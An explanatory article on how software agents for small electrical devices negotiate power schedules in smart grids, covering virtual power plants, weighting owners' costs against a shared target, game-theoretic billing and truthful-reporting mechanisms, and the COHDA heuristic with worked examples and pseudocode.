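# How energy agents negotiate schedules in smart grids, and how they weigh local against global objectives

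## Flexible devices, virtual power plants and the scheduling problem

Schedule negotiation is a way of deciding when small electrical devices run. It is used in smart grids, which are electricity networks where sensors, communication links and software help match production with consumption. Each device or household has an agent, a program that chooses its schedule and exchanges messages with other agents. A schedule is a list of power values, one for each time interval of the planning period. The agents work together, without a central planner, to find schedules that add up to a shared target and still suit the owners.

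When a few large plants supplied nearly all electricity, operators in a control centre knew the limits of every plant and scheduled them all against forecasts of demand and weather, as Hinrichs and Sonnenschein (2015) describe in *Design, Analysis and Evaluation of Control Algorithms for Applications in Smart Grids*. Solar panels and wind turbines have since made supply more dependent on the weather, while electric cars and heat pumps add demand concentrated in particular places and at particular hours. The International Energy Agency concludes in *Electricity 2026* (2026) that power systems will need substantially more flexibility to absorb these changes.

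### Why small devices need joint schedules

The simplest way to steer thousands of devices is to send them all the same price, but then they all respond at once. In *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, Hirth (2026) simulated 100 German households behind one local transformer, half of them with an electric car that charged according to the hourly wholesale price. When prices were fixed in advance, the cars charged in the same cheap hours and the transformer's peak load rose by 260%, even after Hirth allowed for the extra electricity that the cars consume.

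Hirth then let the cars' own demand push up the price in those hours, as it would in a market with millions of them, and the increase shrank to 5%. This seriously weakens the usual case for coordination, because 34 of the 38 simulation studies that Hirth reviewed left this feedback out. It does not refute that case, because the result assumes that retailers anticipate the cars' response correctly and that cars are spread evenly across the country. If they cluster in one affluent neighbourhood, their demand barely changes the national price and the local peak returns.

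*Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks* (2026) simulates electric cars and heat pumps on a feeder, the line that supplies a local group of customers. Price-based scheduling produced the highest peak in every non-trivial case where demand caused the strain, and only scheduling with an explicit grid limit reliably removed the overloads. A central scheduler applied that limit, so the result supports joint scheduling but is not evidence for negotiation between agents. No schedule reduced the strain from solar exports, which loaded the transformer to 128.9% in one summer case.

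### Flexibility

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/943* (2019), as amended in 2024, defines flexibility as the ability of the whole electricity system to adjust to variable generation and consumption and to the availability of the grid. Scheduling requires a narrower definition, in which a device's flexibility is the set of schedules it can carry out within its technical limits.

A small combined heat and power unit illustrates how such a set of feasible schedules arises. The unit burns fuel to make electricity and heat together, mainly to keep a building warm. *Evaluation of a Self-organizing Heuristic for Interdependent Distributed Search Spaces* (Hinrichs, Sonnenschein and Lehnhoff, 2013) simulates units that each serve a four-family house in winter. Each unit produces between 1.3 and 4.7 kW of electricity while running and must stay off for at least two hours after a shutdown.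 If its heat went straight to the radiators, the demand for heat would determine the electrical output almost completely. But the unit also has an 800-litre hot-water store, which takes nearly 19 kWh to warm by 20 degrees. The unit can therefore run hard in the afternoon and let the store heat the house in the evening, or use the stored heat first and replenish it later. Both schedules keep the house equally warm but produce electricity at different times. The set excludes a schedule with an output of 0.8 kW, and one that switches the unit off at 17:00 and on again at 17:30.

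Researchers have represented a unit's feasible schedules in several ways. Hinrichs and colleagues generated a random sample of them from a simulation model of each unit and let the agent pick from that list. The match with the target got worse over longer planning periods, which they attributed to the sample covering too little of what the unit can do. *On local minima in distributed energy scheduling* (Nieße, Bremer and Lehnhoff, 2017) compared lists of 10 to 10,000 schedules with a continuous model, which learns the boundary of the feasible region from examples and moves any infeasible proposal to that boundary. Finer models gave better results on average, but also more bad outliers. *Coordination of Electrical and Heating Resources by Self-Interested Agents* (Schrage, Radler and Nieße, 2025) rejected lists for batteries and heat stores because they would reduce performance too much, and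 instead used an upper and a lower limit on the power available in each interval.

### What a virtual power plant sells

A single 4.7 kW unit is too small to sell anything on a wholesale market. European Union law requires day-ahead and intraday markets to set their minimum bid at 100 kW or less. A text from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, gives a minimum of 1 MW for standard balancing products, which grid operators buy to correct short-term mismatches. It takes 22 units at full output to reach 100 kW and 213 to reach 1 MW.

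A virtual power plant is a group of small generators, storage units and consumers that operates as a single plant. Padullaparti (2025), in *Virtual Power Plants and Distributed Energy Resource Management Systems*, reports that such plants already serve 30 to 60 GW of peak demand in the United States, depending on what one counts. The plants in that overview control and dispatch their devices directly, a step that negotiation between agents would replace.

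A virtual power plant sells a commitment to deliver a certain amount of power at certain times. Hinrichs and Sonnenschein describe a version in which devices form a new group for each sale. The group bids for a specific product on the market and, if the bid succeeds, its members settle their schedules before delivery begins. During delivery they adjust those schedules for breakdowns and forecast errors, and afterwards they divide the revenue and disband. The product sold becomes the target profile, the list of power values that all the schedules should add up to. Missing this target costs money because European Union law makes market participants financially responsible for the imbalances they cause, with exemptions for some small renewable plants.

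Europe's day-ahead market has traded in 15-minute intervals since the delivery day of 1 October 2025, according to the NEMO Committee's *15-Minute MTU in SDAC Was Implemented* (2025), so a target profile for a full day is a list of 96 values.

### The scheduling problem

Once the plant has sold its product, each agent has to pick exactly one schedule from its own finite list, so that the sum comes as close as possible to the target profile. Hinrichs and colleagues call this the multiple-choice combinatorial optimisation problem and write it as

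$$\min \left\| \, c - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{n_i} w_{ij}\, x_{ij} \right\|_1$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j=1}^{n_i} x_{ij} = 1 \ \text{ for each agent } i, \qquad x_{ij} \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Here $c$ is the target profile, $m$ is the number of agents, $n_i$ is the number of schedules on agent $i$'s list, and $w_{ij}$ is the $j$-th schedule on that list. The variable $x_{ij}$ is 1 if agent $i$ picks schedule $j$ and 0 if not. For each agent, these values must add up to 1, so it picks exactly one schedule. The double bars with the subscript 1 denote the sum of the absolute differences across all intervals, so a surplus of 2 kW in one interval and a shortfall of 2 kW in the next count as an error of 4 kW, not zero.

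This distance is the usual global objective, which the whole group should minimise. *The Optimization Trilemma* (Nikolić, Zuziak and Pournaras, 2026) sets up the same choice for I-EPOS, a protocol in which agents pass on sums of schedules. It allows any cost function of the summed schedules in place of the distance.

Scheduling is difficult when the agents' combined schedules must match a target profile, because the value of one agent's schedule then depends on what all the others pick. *Structural Self-adaptation for Decentralized Pervasive Intelligence* (2019) gives the simpler example of minimising total consumption, where each agent could pick its lowest-consumption schedule without sending any messages.

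There are too many combinations of schedules to check them all. In the main test case of Hinrichs and colleagues, 30 units have 2,000 schedules each, which makes $2000^{30}$ combinations, or about $10^{99}$. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need more than $10^{73}$ years. With only ten schedules per unit, it would still need about 30,000 years.

Nieße and colleagues class the problem as weakly NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, but a weakly NP-complete problem can be solved quickly when the numbers involved are small, by keeping a table of the totals that the agents can reach rather than the combinations that produce them. This works well for a single interval, but each further interval adds a dimension to the table. For the 30 units over four hours, or 16 intervals, even a coarse resolution of 1 kW allows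 up to about $10^{34}$ entries.

A central planner does not have to try every combination either. It can rule out whole blocks of them without checking each one, or run a heuristic, a search method that usually finds good solutions but does not guarantee the best one. The size of the problem therefore explains why researchers use heuristics, but not why a heuristic should run on thirty machines instead of one.

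### An example with two agents

An example with two agents and one time interval shows how the agents' choices depend on each other. The target for their combined output is 10 kW. Each schedule has a penalty that represents the local objective, which is the cost or discomfort the schedule causes the device's owner. Agent A can produce 3 kW with a penalty of 0, or 6 kW with a penalty of 2. Agent B can produce 8 kW with a penalty of 0, or 4 kW with a penalty of 1.

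| Agent A | Agent B | Sum | Error | Penalties together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 kW | 8 kW | 11 kW | 1 kW | 0 |
| 6 kW | 4 kW | 10 kW | 0 kW | 3 |
| 3 kW | 4 kW | 7 kW | 3 kW | 1 |
| 6 kW | 8 kW | 14 kW | 4 kW | 2 |

Only 6 + 4 meets the target, but it also carries the highest penalty for the owners. The combination 3 + 8 carries no penalty and misses the target by 1 kW. The better choice depends on how a missed kilowatt compares with a unit of penalty, which each agent determines through its altruism weight α, the share of its decision based on the global objective.

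Agents can get stuck even if they ignore the penalties. Suppose A starts at 3 kW and B at 8 kW, which misses the target by 1 kW. If A alone switches to 6 kW, the error grows to 4 kW. If B alone switches to 4 kW, it grows to 3 kW. Neither agent can reduce the error by itself, although they would hit the target exactly if both switched.

### What negotiation means here

Energy agents negotiate by repeatedly exchanging proposed schedules until no agent changes its choice. Each agent treats the choices it has learned from others as fixed for the moment, looks for which of its own schedules best fills the remaining gap, and passes on the result if it is an improvement. In COHDA, a protocol in which agents pass on every choice they know of, the exchange ends when all agents hold the same solution and send no more messages.

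That end state means only that no agent sees a better choice, which is also true at 3 + 8. Bremer and Lehnhoff wrote in *Privacy-Preserving Self-Organization in Distributed Energy Scheduling* (2025) that COHDA can escape such dead ends because its agents search different regions in parallel and can revise earlier choices when newer information arrives. This does not guarantee that the agents will find the best combination.

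Agents in a virtual power plant share a target and exchange proposed schedules, leaving the division of revenue until afterwards. This differs from haggling over a price, where buyer and seller want opposite things and can meet halfway. Agents often cannot meet halfway because their devices cannot run at the power level in between. Agent A, for example, cannot produce 4.5 kW, and a heat and power unit with a minimum output of 1.3 kW cannot run at 0.65 kW, midway between off and that minimum.

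*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) describes a process closer to haggling, in which agents follow written instructions to agree on power levels through a mediator. The mediator proposes a weighted average of their positions. Each agent chooses a factor between 0 and 1 that sets how far it moves towards the latest average, and the mediator gives more weight to agents that concede more. Agents that don't agree within ten rounds face exclusion from future rounds. The paper uses "flexibility" to mean willingness to give way, not what a device can do.

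### The case against a central planner

COHDA's developers argue on the University of Oldenburg's *COHDA* page that collecting all the data in one place, as a central planner would, might violate privacy or exceed the available bandwidth. But negotiating agents also exchange data, so removing the planner may only mean that many agents, rather than one planner, receive private data. Bremer and Lehnhoff cite simulations in which an observer derived heating profiles, working hours and machine use from the schedules that agents exchanged, and others that reconstructed individual electricity tariffs.

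Another argument is that only a device's own agent knows the device's limits, and that some sets of feasible schedules are too large to list and send anywhere. Missing information certainly hurts central control. In *Residential Peak Load Reduction via Direct Load Control under Limited Information* (2026), a central controller with little information about the devices achieved 43.3% of the cut in daily peaks that an ideal controller with perfect information would achieve in summer, and 27.8% in winter. That perfect information included future hot water demand and charging sessions, which no local agent would know for certain, so the gap overstates what negotiation could recover. The comparison did not include negotiating agents.

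Advocates of decentralisation also warn that a central planner is a single point of failure, because every device loses its source of schedules if the planner breaks down. The 2013 version of COHDA did not fully remove this weakness. Hinrichs and colleagues acknowledge that the agents searched for schedules without a central operator but still needed one to broadcast the target and detect when the negotiation had ended. They proposed that agents could detect the end themselves and nominate a spokesperson to announce the result. On a real market, some party would still have to place the bid and take financial responsibility for the imbalances.

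## Weighing an owner's interest against the shared target

Agents A and B can meet their shared 10 kW target exactly with schedules of 6 kW and 4 kW, or choose 3 kW and 8 kW, which is easier on their owners but overshoots the target by 1 kW. Hinrichs and colleagues settle such choices by giving each agent an altruism weight, α, which sets how it balances its owner's interest against the shared target.

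### The weighted sum

In their model, agent $i$ looks for the schedule that minimises

$$z_i = \alpha_i\, z_i^1 + (1-\alpha_i)\, z_i^2 .$$

Here $z_i^1$ is the global error, the distance between the target profile and the sum of the agent's own schedule and the schedules it believes the other agents have chosen. The second term, $z_i^2$, is the local penalty of the schedule the agent picks. The weight $\alpha_i$ ranges from 0, where the agent ignores the target, to 1, where it ignores its owner's interest. Agents send each other their schedules but not their penalties.

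The group should minimise the sum of all the $z_i$. Suppose both agents use the same α. At 3 + 8, each agent counts an error of 1 kW and no penalty, so the sum is 2α. At 6 + 4, there is no error and the penalties are 2 and 1, so the sum is 3(1 − α). The exact match has the lower sum when 3(1 − α) < 2α, which means α > 0.6. The other two combinations give 1 + 5α for 3 + 4 and 2 + 6α for 6 + 8, which are always higher than 2α.

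The factor of 2 in 2α appears because both agents count the same missing kilowatt. If the group counted it once, the threshold would be 0.75. With $m$ agents, the sum includes it $m$ times, so a given α puts more weight on a missing kilowatt in a plant with more agents.

The weight α determines which combination is best, but the agents may not find it. They can get stuck at 3 + 8 at any α, even at 0.9, where 6 + 4 is clearly better for the group, because an agent that switches alone increases both its own penalty and the error. An agent also can't calculate the group's sum, because it doesn't know the others' penalties.

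The threshold also depends on the scales used for the error and the penalties. If the agents measure the error in watts, 3 + 8 has an error term of 2,000α, and the exact match becomes the better choice once α exceeds about 0.0015. If they multiply the penalties by ten instead, the threshold rises to about 0.94. The effect of setting α to 0.5 therefore depends on both scales. When Hinrichs and colleagues tested this value, they drew each penalty at random between zero and the highest value in the target profile, so their "equal" weighting depended on that range.

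Dividing each objective by its worst possible value removes the units, but makes the threshold depend on the worst available schedules, even useless ones. The worst error in the example is 4 kW and the worst total penalty is 3, which puts the threshold at 0.67. If agent B could also produce 20 kW without a penalty, the worst error would rise to 16 kW and the threshold to 0.89, even though that schedule is useless here.

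### A charge for missing the target

Schrage and colleagues start from the owner's profit and subtract a charge for missing the target. The signs in their printed formula would reward an agent for missing the heat target and for using fuel. With signs that match their description, the profit of agent $a$ is

$$u(a) = \gamma_a P_a + \delta_a H_a - p_P\,|P_a - \Delta P|^{p_e} - p_H\,|H_a - \Delta H|^{p_e} - \theta_a F_a .$$

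The agent earns $\gamma_a$ for each unit of electrical power $P_a$ and $\delta_a$ for each unit of heat $H_a$, and pays $\theta_a$ for each unit of fuel or other resource $F_a$. The gaps between the group's schedules and its power and heat targets are $\Delta P$ and $\Delta H$. The coefficients $p_P$ and $p_H$ set the penalty for leaving those gaps, and the exponent $p_e$ sets how steeply the penalty grows.

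An exponent above 1 makes the penalty per missed kilowatt grow with the size of the miss, whereas the weighted sum penalizes every missed kilowatt equally. With a coefficient of 1 and an exponent of 2, the penalty is 1 for a miss of 1 kW and 16 for a miss of 4 kW. An agent that could earn 2 by withholding power would accept the small miss and avoid the large one. Schrage and colleagues advise setting the penalty so that it outweighs profit when the miss is large.

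This formulation suits a plant whose imbalance price is known in advance, because that price can replace a guessed weight. Without such a price, someone still has to tune the coefficients, and Schrage and colleagues suggest that clear rules such as strict priorities might work better.

### Priorities and preferences

Under strict priority, the agents first minimise the error and use the penalties only to choose among equally accurate combinations. This rule selects 6 + 4 in the example, and would do so even if the penalties were a hundred times higher. It doesn't require weighting the error against the penalties or expressing them in a common unit. It suits a target that the plant must not miss, such as a limit that protects a transformer, but is a poor rule when missing by a kilowatt matters little. If the plant tolerates any error up to 1 kW, the agents can choose 3 + 8 instead and spare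 both owners.

Owners also have preferences that fall short of hard limits. Nieße, Sonnenschein and colleagues (2016), in *Local Soft Constraints in Distributed Energy Scheduling*, took the example of cold starts, which wear out the engine of a heat and power unit. They score a schedule $s$ by

$$I(s) = \left(1 - \frac{cs_s}{cs_{\max}}\right)^2,$$

where $cs_s$ is the number of cold starts in the schedule and $cs_{\max}$ is the highest number in the unit's sample of schedules, which was 9 in their test. They write that the square punishes rising numbers disproportionately. In fact the first cold start lowers the score by 0.21 and the ninth by only 0.01, so the formula mainly rewards schedules with none at all.

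The agent calculates the schedule that would exactly fill the remaining gap and gives it the best possible score. A learned model of the device then returns a nearby schedule that the device can run. The agent evaluates this schedule only against the target, so it doesn't need to know anyone else's preferences. Technical limits therefore take priority over the target, and the target over the owner's wishes.

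For one target, the method raised the number of schedules without a cold start from 257 to 363 out of 1,500, while the match with the target stayed at about 99%. The plant had spare flexibility, so many combinations served the target almost equally well. Nieße and colleagues leave open what happens when flexibility is scarce. The method also still contains a hidden weight, because the score is one number alongside the power values and its influence depends on how many intervals the schedule has.

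### Searching for the whole Pareto front

An operator who doesn't yet know what a missed kilowatt is worth may want to see the possible trade-offs before choosing. These form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. In the example, the front consists of 3 + 8 and 6 + 4.

Repeating the weighted sum with many values of α can miss parts of the front. Suppose agent A also has a schedule of 5.5 kW with a penalty of 1. Together with B's 4 kW, this misses the target by 0.5 kW at a total penalty of 2. The new combination has a smaller error than 3 + 8 and a lower penalty than 6 + 4, so it belongs to the front. Its weighted cost is 2 − α, which is lower than 2α only if α exceeds 0.67 and lower than 3(1 − α) only if α is below 0.5. No value of α satisfies both conditions. On a plot of error against penalty, the new point lies above the straight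 line between the other two, and a weighted sum never selects such a point.

Bremer and Lehnhoff (2019), in *Towards fully Decentralized Multi-Objective Energy Scheduling*, therefore let each agent hold a set of schedules, one for each joint solution under negotiation. The agent varies its own schedules at random and discards the worst solutions. It compares the new set with the old one by hypervolume, the area between the front and a reference point that is worse than every solution. With a reference point at an error of 2 kW and a penalty of 4, the two original combinations cover an area of 5. Adding the combination 5.5 + 4 raises the area to 5.5, so the search keeps this combination, which no weight would select.

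In a test with four agents, no agent found a solution that was worse on both objectives than another agent's. With 50 agents, some did, even after 5,000 rounds of variation in each decision. A more basic limitation is that each agent has to evaluate every objective for the whole group, which it can't do for costs that other owners keep private. Bremer and Lehnhoff set this problem aside and tested objectives such as even output, so their results don't show that agents can map the trade-off between the target and private costs.

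Stark, Frost and Nebel-Wenner (2024), in *Distributed Multi-objective Optimization in Cyber-Physical Energy Systems*, developed the method further. On a mathematical test problem whose front has a dent, their agents reached a hypervolume of 6.904 out of a possible 6.923, slightly more than a standard central method achieved. Stark et al. fixed the reference point in advance, because agents that keep moving it can disagree about which set is better and cycle without settling. This requires knowing the worst value of each objective beforehand.

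In their test with 30 heat and power units and wind plants, one version of the search sent about 37,000 messages and found only part of the front, while another covered the full range but needed about 230,000. The operator must still choose a point on the front afterwards, which means deciding then what a missed kilowatt is worth.

### Why owners might hold back

All these formulations assume that owners state their weights, penalties and flexibility honestly. Hinrichs and colleagues asked how to keep the system from collapsing if agents may choose α themselves, and left the question to future work.

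Two other agents, C and D, have a joint target of 10 kW. Each can produce 4 kW without a penalty, or 6 kW at a penalty of 2 for C and 2.5 for D. The plant pays 1.5 for each kilowatt it misses and splits the bill equally between the two owners. If C alone runs at 6 kW, the group meets the target at a total cost of 2. If neither does, the plant misses by 2 kW and pays 3, or 1.5 per owner. C's owner would rather pay 1.5 than bear a penalty of 2, and D's owner has even less reason to step in, so both hold back and the total cost is 3 instead of 2.

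The altruism weight can overcome this if the plant sets it, but when owners set their own, the less altruistic owner gains. Suppose C uses an α of 0.9 and D an α of 0.1, and both start at 4 kW. For C, staying has a cost of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and switching has a cost of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so it switches. For D, staying has a cost of 0.2 and switching would have a cost of 2.25. The group meets its target and C's owner bears the whole burden. D's owner could get the same result with an α that raises no suspicion by leaving the 6 kW schedule off the list. The others would find this hard to detect, because only D's agent has information about what the device can do.

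### What scheduling games prove

Game theory can be used to work out where a group ends up if every member looks after itself. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Mohsenian-Rad, Wong and colleagues (2010), in *Autonomous Demand Side Management Based on Game-Theoretic Energy Consumption Scheduling*, designed a billing scheme under which selfish households reach the best outcome for the group.

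Each household has appliances that need a fixed amount of energy within a time window. The cost of supplying the total load $L_h$ in hour $h$ is $C_h(L_h)$, and each additional kilowatt-hour costs more than the one before. Household $n$ uses energy $E_n$ over the day and pays

$$b_n = \frac{\kappa E_n}{\sum_m E_m} \sum_h C_h(L_h),$$

where $\kappa$ is 1 if the utility only covers its costs and larger if it makes a profit. Scheduling doesn't change $E_n$, so every household pays a fixed share of the same total. It can lower its own bill only by lowering the cost for everyone.

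From this, Mohsenian-Rad and colleagues prove that there is a unique equilibrium and that it minimises the total cost. Strictly, only the total load in each hour is unique, since two identical cars could swap charging times without changing that total. The households reach the equilibrium by taking turns, each choosing its best schedule given the load of the others. Mohsenian-Rad and colleagues also prove that no household gains by announcing a false schedule. In a simulation of ten households, the method reduced the daily cost from $44.77 to $37.90.

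The billing method resolves the conflict partly by leaving out discomfort. The model assumes that an owner doesn't care when the dishwasher runs within its declared window, and the window isn't verified. An owner who would merely prefer to run the dishwasher at 19:00 can declare that it has to run then. If that household uses a tenth of the group's energy, it pays only a tenth of the extra cost it causes.

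Billing each hour separately makes such inflexibility more expensive for the household responsible. Under the rule that Jacquot, Beaude and colleagues (2017), in *Demand Side Management in the Smart Grid*, studied, a household that uses a fifth of the power in an hour pays a fifth of that hour's cost. But the households no longer all minimise the same quantity, so their equilibrium can cost more than the best joint schedule. The price of anarchy measures this loss. It is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. For an hourly cost of $a_2 L^2 + a_1 L$, Jacquot and colleagues prove that

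$$\text{PoA} \le 1 + \frac{3}{4}\, \sup_h \frac{1}{1 + a_1^h / (a_2^h\, \bar{\ell}^h)},$$

where $\bar{\ell}^h$ is the upper limit on the flexible load in hour $h$ and the supremum selects the hour with the largest value. Selfish scheduling can therefore never raise the cost by more than 75%. The bound is much tighter when the linear term $a_1 L$ dominates. In their simulation of 30 Texas households, with an average fixed load and a flexible load of at most 40 kWh in every hour, the formula would allow a loss of about 10%. The loss they actually observed was at most 0.1%.

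Related work suggests that this kind of billing has a stable outcome. *Autonomous Demand Side Management based on Energy Consumption Scheduling* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2013) derives conditions for a unique equilibrium and a method that reaches it when a central unit sends everyone the total load. *Analysis and Implementation of a Hourly Billing Mechanism for Demand Response Management* (Jacquot, Beaude and colleagues, 2017) also gives an upper limit on how long households need to reach equilibrium when they take turns.

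### What carries over to discrete schedules

The proofs by Mohsenian-Rad and colleagues assume that an appliance can spread its energy over the hours in any proportion. Najy, Crandall and Zeineldin (2013) object in *A Critical Assessment of Cost-Based Nash Methods for Demand Scheduling* that a typical appliance draws a fixed power once it is on, so the household can only choose when to start it, which amounts to picking one schedule from a list.

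Their counterexample has two households and three time slots, and the cost of each slot in cents is the square of its load in kWh. Household 1 has a fixed load of 1 kWh in slot 1 and a movable load of 2 kWh. Household 2 has a fixed load of 5 kWh in slot 2 and a movable load of 2.5 kWh. The best arrangement puts the 2 kWh in slot 1 and the 2.5 kWh in slot 3, for a total of 40.25 cents. If the two movable loads are swapped, the total is 41.25 cents. From that arrangement, the total would rise to 55.25 cents if only household 1 moved its load to slot 1, and to 46.25 cents if only household 2 moved its load to slot 3. Neither household therefore moves, just as agents A and B stay at 3 + 8.

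In a larger case with six households, Najy and colleagues found 50 equilibria among 46,656 possible outcomes. Households that started from random schedules and took turns reached the cheapest equilibrium in only 5.7% of 100,000 runs, but the worst one they reached cost about 3% more than the best. With ten households and 20 movable loads each, the peak was almost always within 2% of ideal. The method isn't guaranteed to find an optimal result when schedules are discrete, but it performed well in these small simulations.

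Najy and colleagues conclude that convergence is no longer guaranteed either. Under daily billing, this is true only of convergence to the best schedule, and the households will still settle on some combination of schedules. Every switch that lowers one household's bill also lowers the total cost, so the group can never return to an earlier combination, and there are only finitely many. The cheapest combination also remains an equilibrium. The results of Jacquot and colleagues for hourly billing are harder to carry over, because their proofs use derivatives, which don't exist when households choose from a list of separate schedules.

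Preferences weaken the result further. Najy and colleagues describe two households that would use different slots if only cost mattered. When both value slot 1 at 3 and slot 2 at 1, both choose slot 1 and the peak rises. In this example, the households' combined benefit is 2 either way, so the higher peak harms the grid but not the households as a group. They also note that a household can report a movable load as fixed to claim a popular slot and push the others out.

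### Paying for truthful reports

A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism removes the gain from such lies by charging each participant for the cost it imposes on everyone else. Jacquot and colleagues write the bill as

$$b_n = \sum_h C_h(L_h) - C^*_{-n},$$

where $C^*_{-n}$ is the lowest cost the group could achieve without household $n$. The household can't influence that second term, so it can reduce its bill only by helping to reduce the total cost. Samadi, Mohsenian-Rad and colleagues (2012), in *Advanced demand side management for the future smart grid using mechanism design*, extend the idea to households with preferences. Each reports information about its demand, and the mechanism maximises the benefit to all users minus the cost of energy. They show that truthful reporting is then in each user's interest.

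For agents C and D, the mechanism works like an auction for the job of running at 6 kW. Suppose the plant now bears the imbalance charge. The plant gives the job to the agent that reports the lower penalty and pays that agent what the next-best option would have cost. C wins with a report of 2 and receives 2.5, because using D would have cost the plant 2.5. C would still receive 2.5 if it reported 2.4, and would lose the job if it reported 2.6, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. The plant pays 2.5 and avoids an imbalance charge of 3.

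The payments don't generally add up to the system's cost. If two households each need 1 kWh in the same hour and the cost is the square of the load, the total cost is 4. Serving either household alone would cost 1, so each pays the 3 it adds, and the utility collects 6. Jacquot and colleagues rescale the bills to match the total cost. But the scaling factor depends on what households report, so the argument for honest reporting no longer fully applies.

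Unlike the results on daily and hourly billing, the argument for truthful payments doesn't depend on continuous power or a particular cost curve, so it also holds for discrete schedules. But the plant must find the exact best combination, once with everyone and once without each participant. For 30 units, that means solving 31 versions of a problem already too large to search exhaustively. If the plant uses a heuristic instead, an owner might gain from a false report that happens to steer the search towards a better result. Owners must also report their demand to whoever calculates the payments, which brings back the central collection of private data that negotiation was meant to avoid.

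## COHDA, in which agents pass on every choice they know of

COHDA, the Combinatorial Optimization Heuristic for Distributed Agents, does not need a central party or the exact best combination of schedules, whereas payments that reward truthful reports require both. Each agent searches only its own schedules, and the agents coordinate by passing on every choice they know of. The 2013 version by Hinrichs and colleagues can include owners' penalties, but its steps are easiest to follow when the altruism weight α is 1 and only the target counts.

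### The communication graph and the two records

Each agent exchanges messages with its neighbours in a graph. The graph has to be connected, meaning that a path leads from every agent to every other, but it need not follow the power lines. Hinrichs and colleagues tested a plain ring, in which each agent has two neighbours, and rings with extra links between random pairs. In a plain ring of 30 agents, information takes 15 steps to reach the far side. Most of their tests added 60 random links, which gave each agent six neighbours on average. Extra links shorten the paths, but every change then causes more messages.

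Each agent keeps two configurations, which record the schedule chosen by every agent it knows of. The believed configuration contains the latest choice it has heard of from each of the others. Every entry has a counter, which an agent raises by one whenever it changes its own choice. If B has heard that A switched to 6 kW, with a counter of 5, and a slower message then reports that A chose 3 kW, with a counter of 4, B ignores the older choice. The agents don't need synchronised clocks, because each counter only orders one agent's choices. The believed configuration can still be out of date, because A may have switched again while the message was on its way.

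The best configuration is the one with the smallest error that the agent has found or received so far. Without it, agents can keep switching schedules forever. For example, suppose C and D can each produce 4 or 6 kW, have a joint target of 10 kW, and both start at 6 kW. Each calculates that it could meet the target by dropping to 4 kW, but if both drop at once, they produce only 8 kW. Each then calculates that it should go back to 6 kW, and the cycle can repeat. An agent that remembers the best configuration adopts a new schedule only if that reduces the error further, and otherwise returns to its own schedule in that configuration.

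A message contains both configurations in full. For 30 agents and a day of 96 intervals, that is up to 5,760 power values, and this total grows in proportion to the number of agents. In 2025, Bremer and Lehnhoff replaced the schedules in these messages with identifying codes and let the agents calculate the sum jointly, which protects privacy but adds messages to every decision.

### Update, choose and publish

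After the start, an agent acts only when a message arrives. It then goes through three steps:

```
each agent i stores
    believed   latest known schedule and counter of every agent
    best       best configuration seen so far

when a message (believed', best') arrives:

    # update
    for each agent k in believed':
        if believed has no entry for k, or an entry with a lower counter:
            believed[k] = believed'[k]
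    if best' beats best:
        best = best'

    # choose
    s = own schedule with the smallest error, given the others in believed
    trial = believed, with s as the choice of agent i
    if trial beats best:
        best = trial
        choice = s
    else:
        choice = schedule of agent i in best
    if choice differs from the previous one:
        raise own counter by 1
    believed[i] = choice and counter

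    # publish
    if believed or best has changed:
        send (believed, best) to all neighbours
```

In this pseudocode, one configuration is better than another if it covers more agents, or if it covers the same number with a smaller error. Hinrichs and colleagues mention only solution quality, but a configuration with a missing agent can have a smaller error than any complete one. For example, if A and B had a target of 8.5 kW, B's 8 kW alone would miss it by 0.5 kW, while every combination of their schedules would miss it by at least 1.5 kW.

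An agent that returns to an earlier schedule must also raise its counter, or its neighbours will discard the update as out of date.

The agents also need a rule for ties. When C and D both switch from 6 to 4 kW, C records a best configuration with itself at 4 kW and D at 6 kW, while D records the reverse. Both configurations have an error of zero, so neither replaces the other. The agents stop at 4 kW each, although both have recorded a total of 10 kW. They would reach the same configuration if, for instance, they preferred the one found by the agent with the lower ID number.

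### How the starting agent changes the result

Agents A and B share a target of 10 kW. A can produce 3 or 6 kW, B can produce 8 or 4 kW, and α is 1. If A starts, it knows of no other agent. Producing 3 kW would miss the target by 7 kW and producing 6 kW by 4 kW, so A picks 6 kW. B then compares 6 + 8, which misses by 4 kW, with 6 + 4, which meets the target exactly, and answers with 4 kW.

If B starts, it picks 8 kW, because that misses the target by 2 kW, while 4 kW would miss it by 6 kW. A then picks 3 kW, because 3 + 8 misses by 1 kW, while 6 + 8 would miss by 4 kW. Neither agent can get closer to the target by changing only its own choice, so they agree on this combination even though it is not the best one.

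If both start at once, they reach the exact match:

| Step | A's choice | B's choice | Sum | A's best configuration | B's best configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 kW | 8 kW | 14 kW | A alone at 6 | B alone at 8 |
| 2 | 3 kW | 4 kW | 7 kW | 3 + 8, error 1 kW | 6 + 4, error 0 kW |
| 3 | 6 kW | 4 kW | 10 kW | 6 + 4, error 0 kW | 6 + 4, error 0 kW |

In step 2, each agent responds to a choice that the other is just abandoning, and the actual sum falls to 7 kW. But B has found the configuration 6 + 4, and when its message arrives, A adopts that configuration and returns to 6 kW. Bremer and Lehnhoff attribute COHDA's ability to escape dead ends to this kind of parallel search. In their description, however, the negotiation starts with one arbitrarily chosen agent, so with only A and B the result would depend on which one started.

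### Why the negotiation ends

*Selbstorganisierte Einsatzplanung dezentraler Akteure im Smart Grid* (Hinrichs, 2014) proved that COHDA converges and terminates. *A distributed combinatorial optimisation heuristic for the scheduling of energy resources* (Hinrichs and Sonnenschein, 2017) proved both properties for unreliable networks, such as those with delayed messages. Hinrichs and Sonnenschein (2015) sketched the argument in three stages, each of which takes finite time.

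The agents first assemble a complete configuration. Each choice spreads along the graph, and every agent that learns of it adds a schedule of its own, so eventually some agent has a configuration that covers everyone. From then on, agents replace their best configuration only with a better one. If every agent has a finite list of schedules, there are finitely many configurations, so the improvements must stop. The final configuration then spreads from neighbour to neighbour until every agent has adopted it and returned to its own schedule in that configuration. The agents then stop sending messages because they have nothing new to publish.

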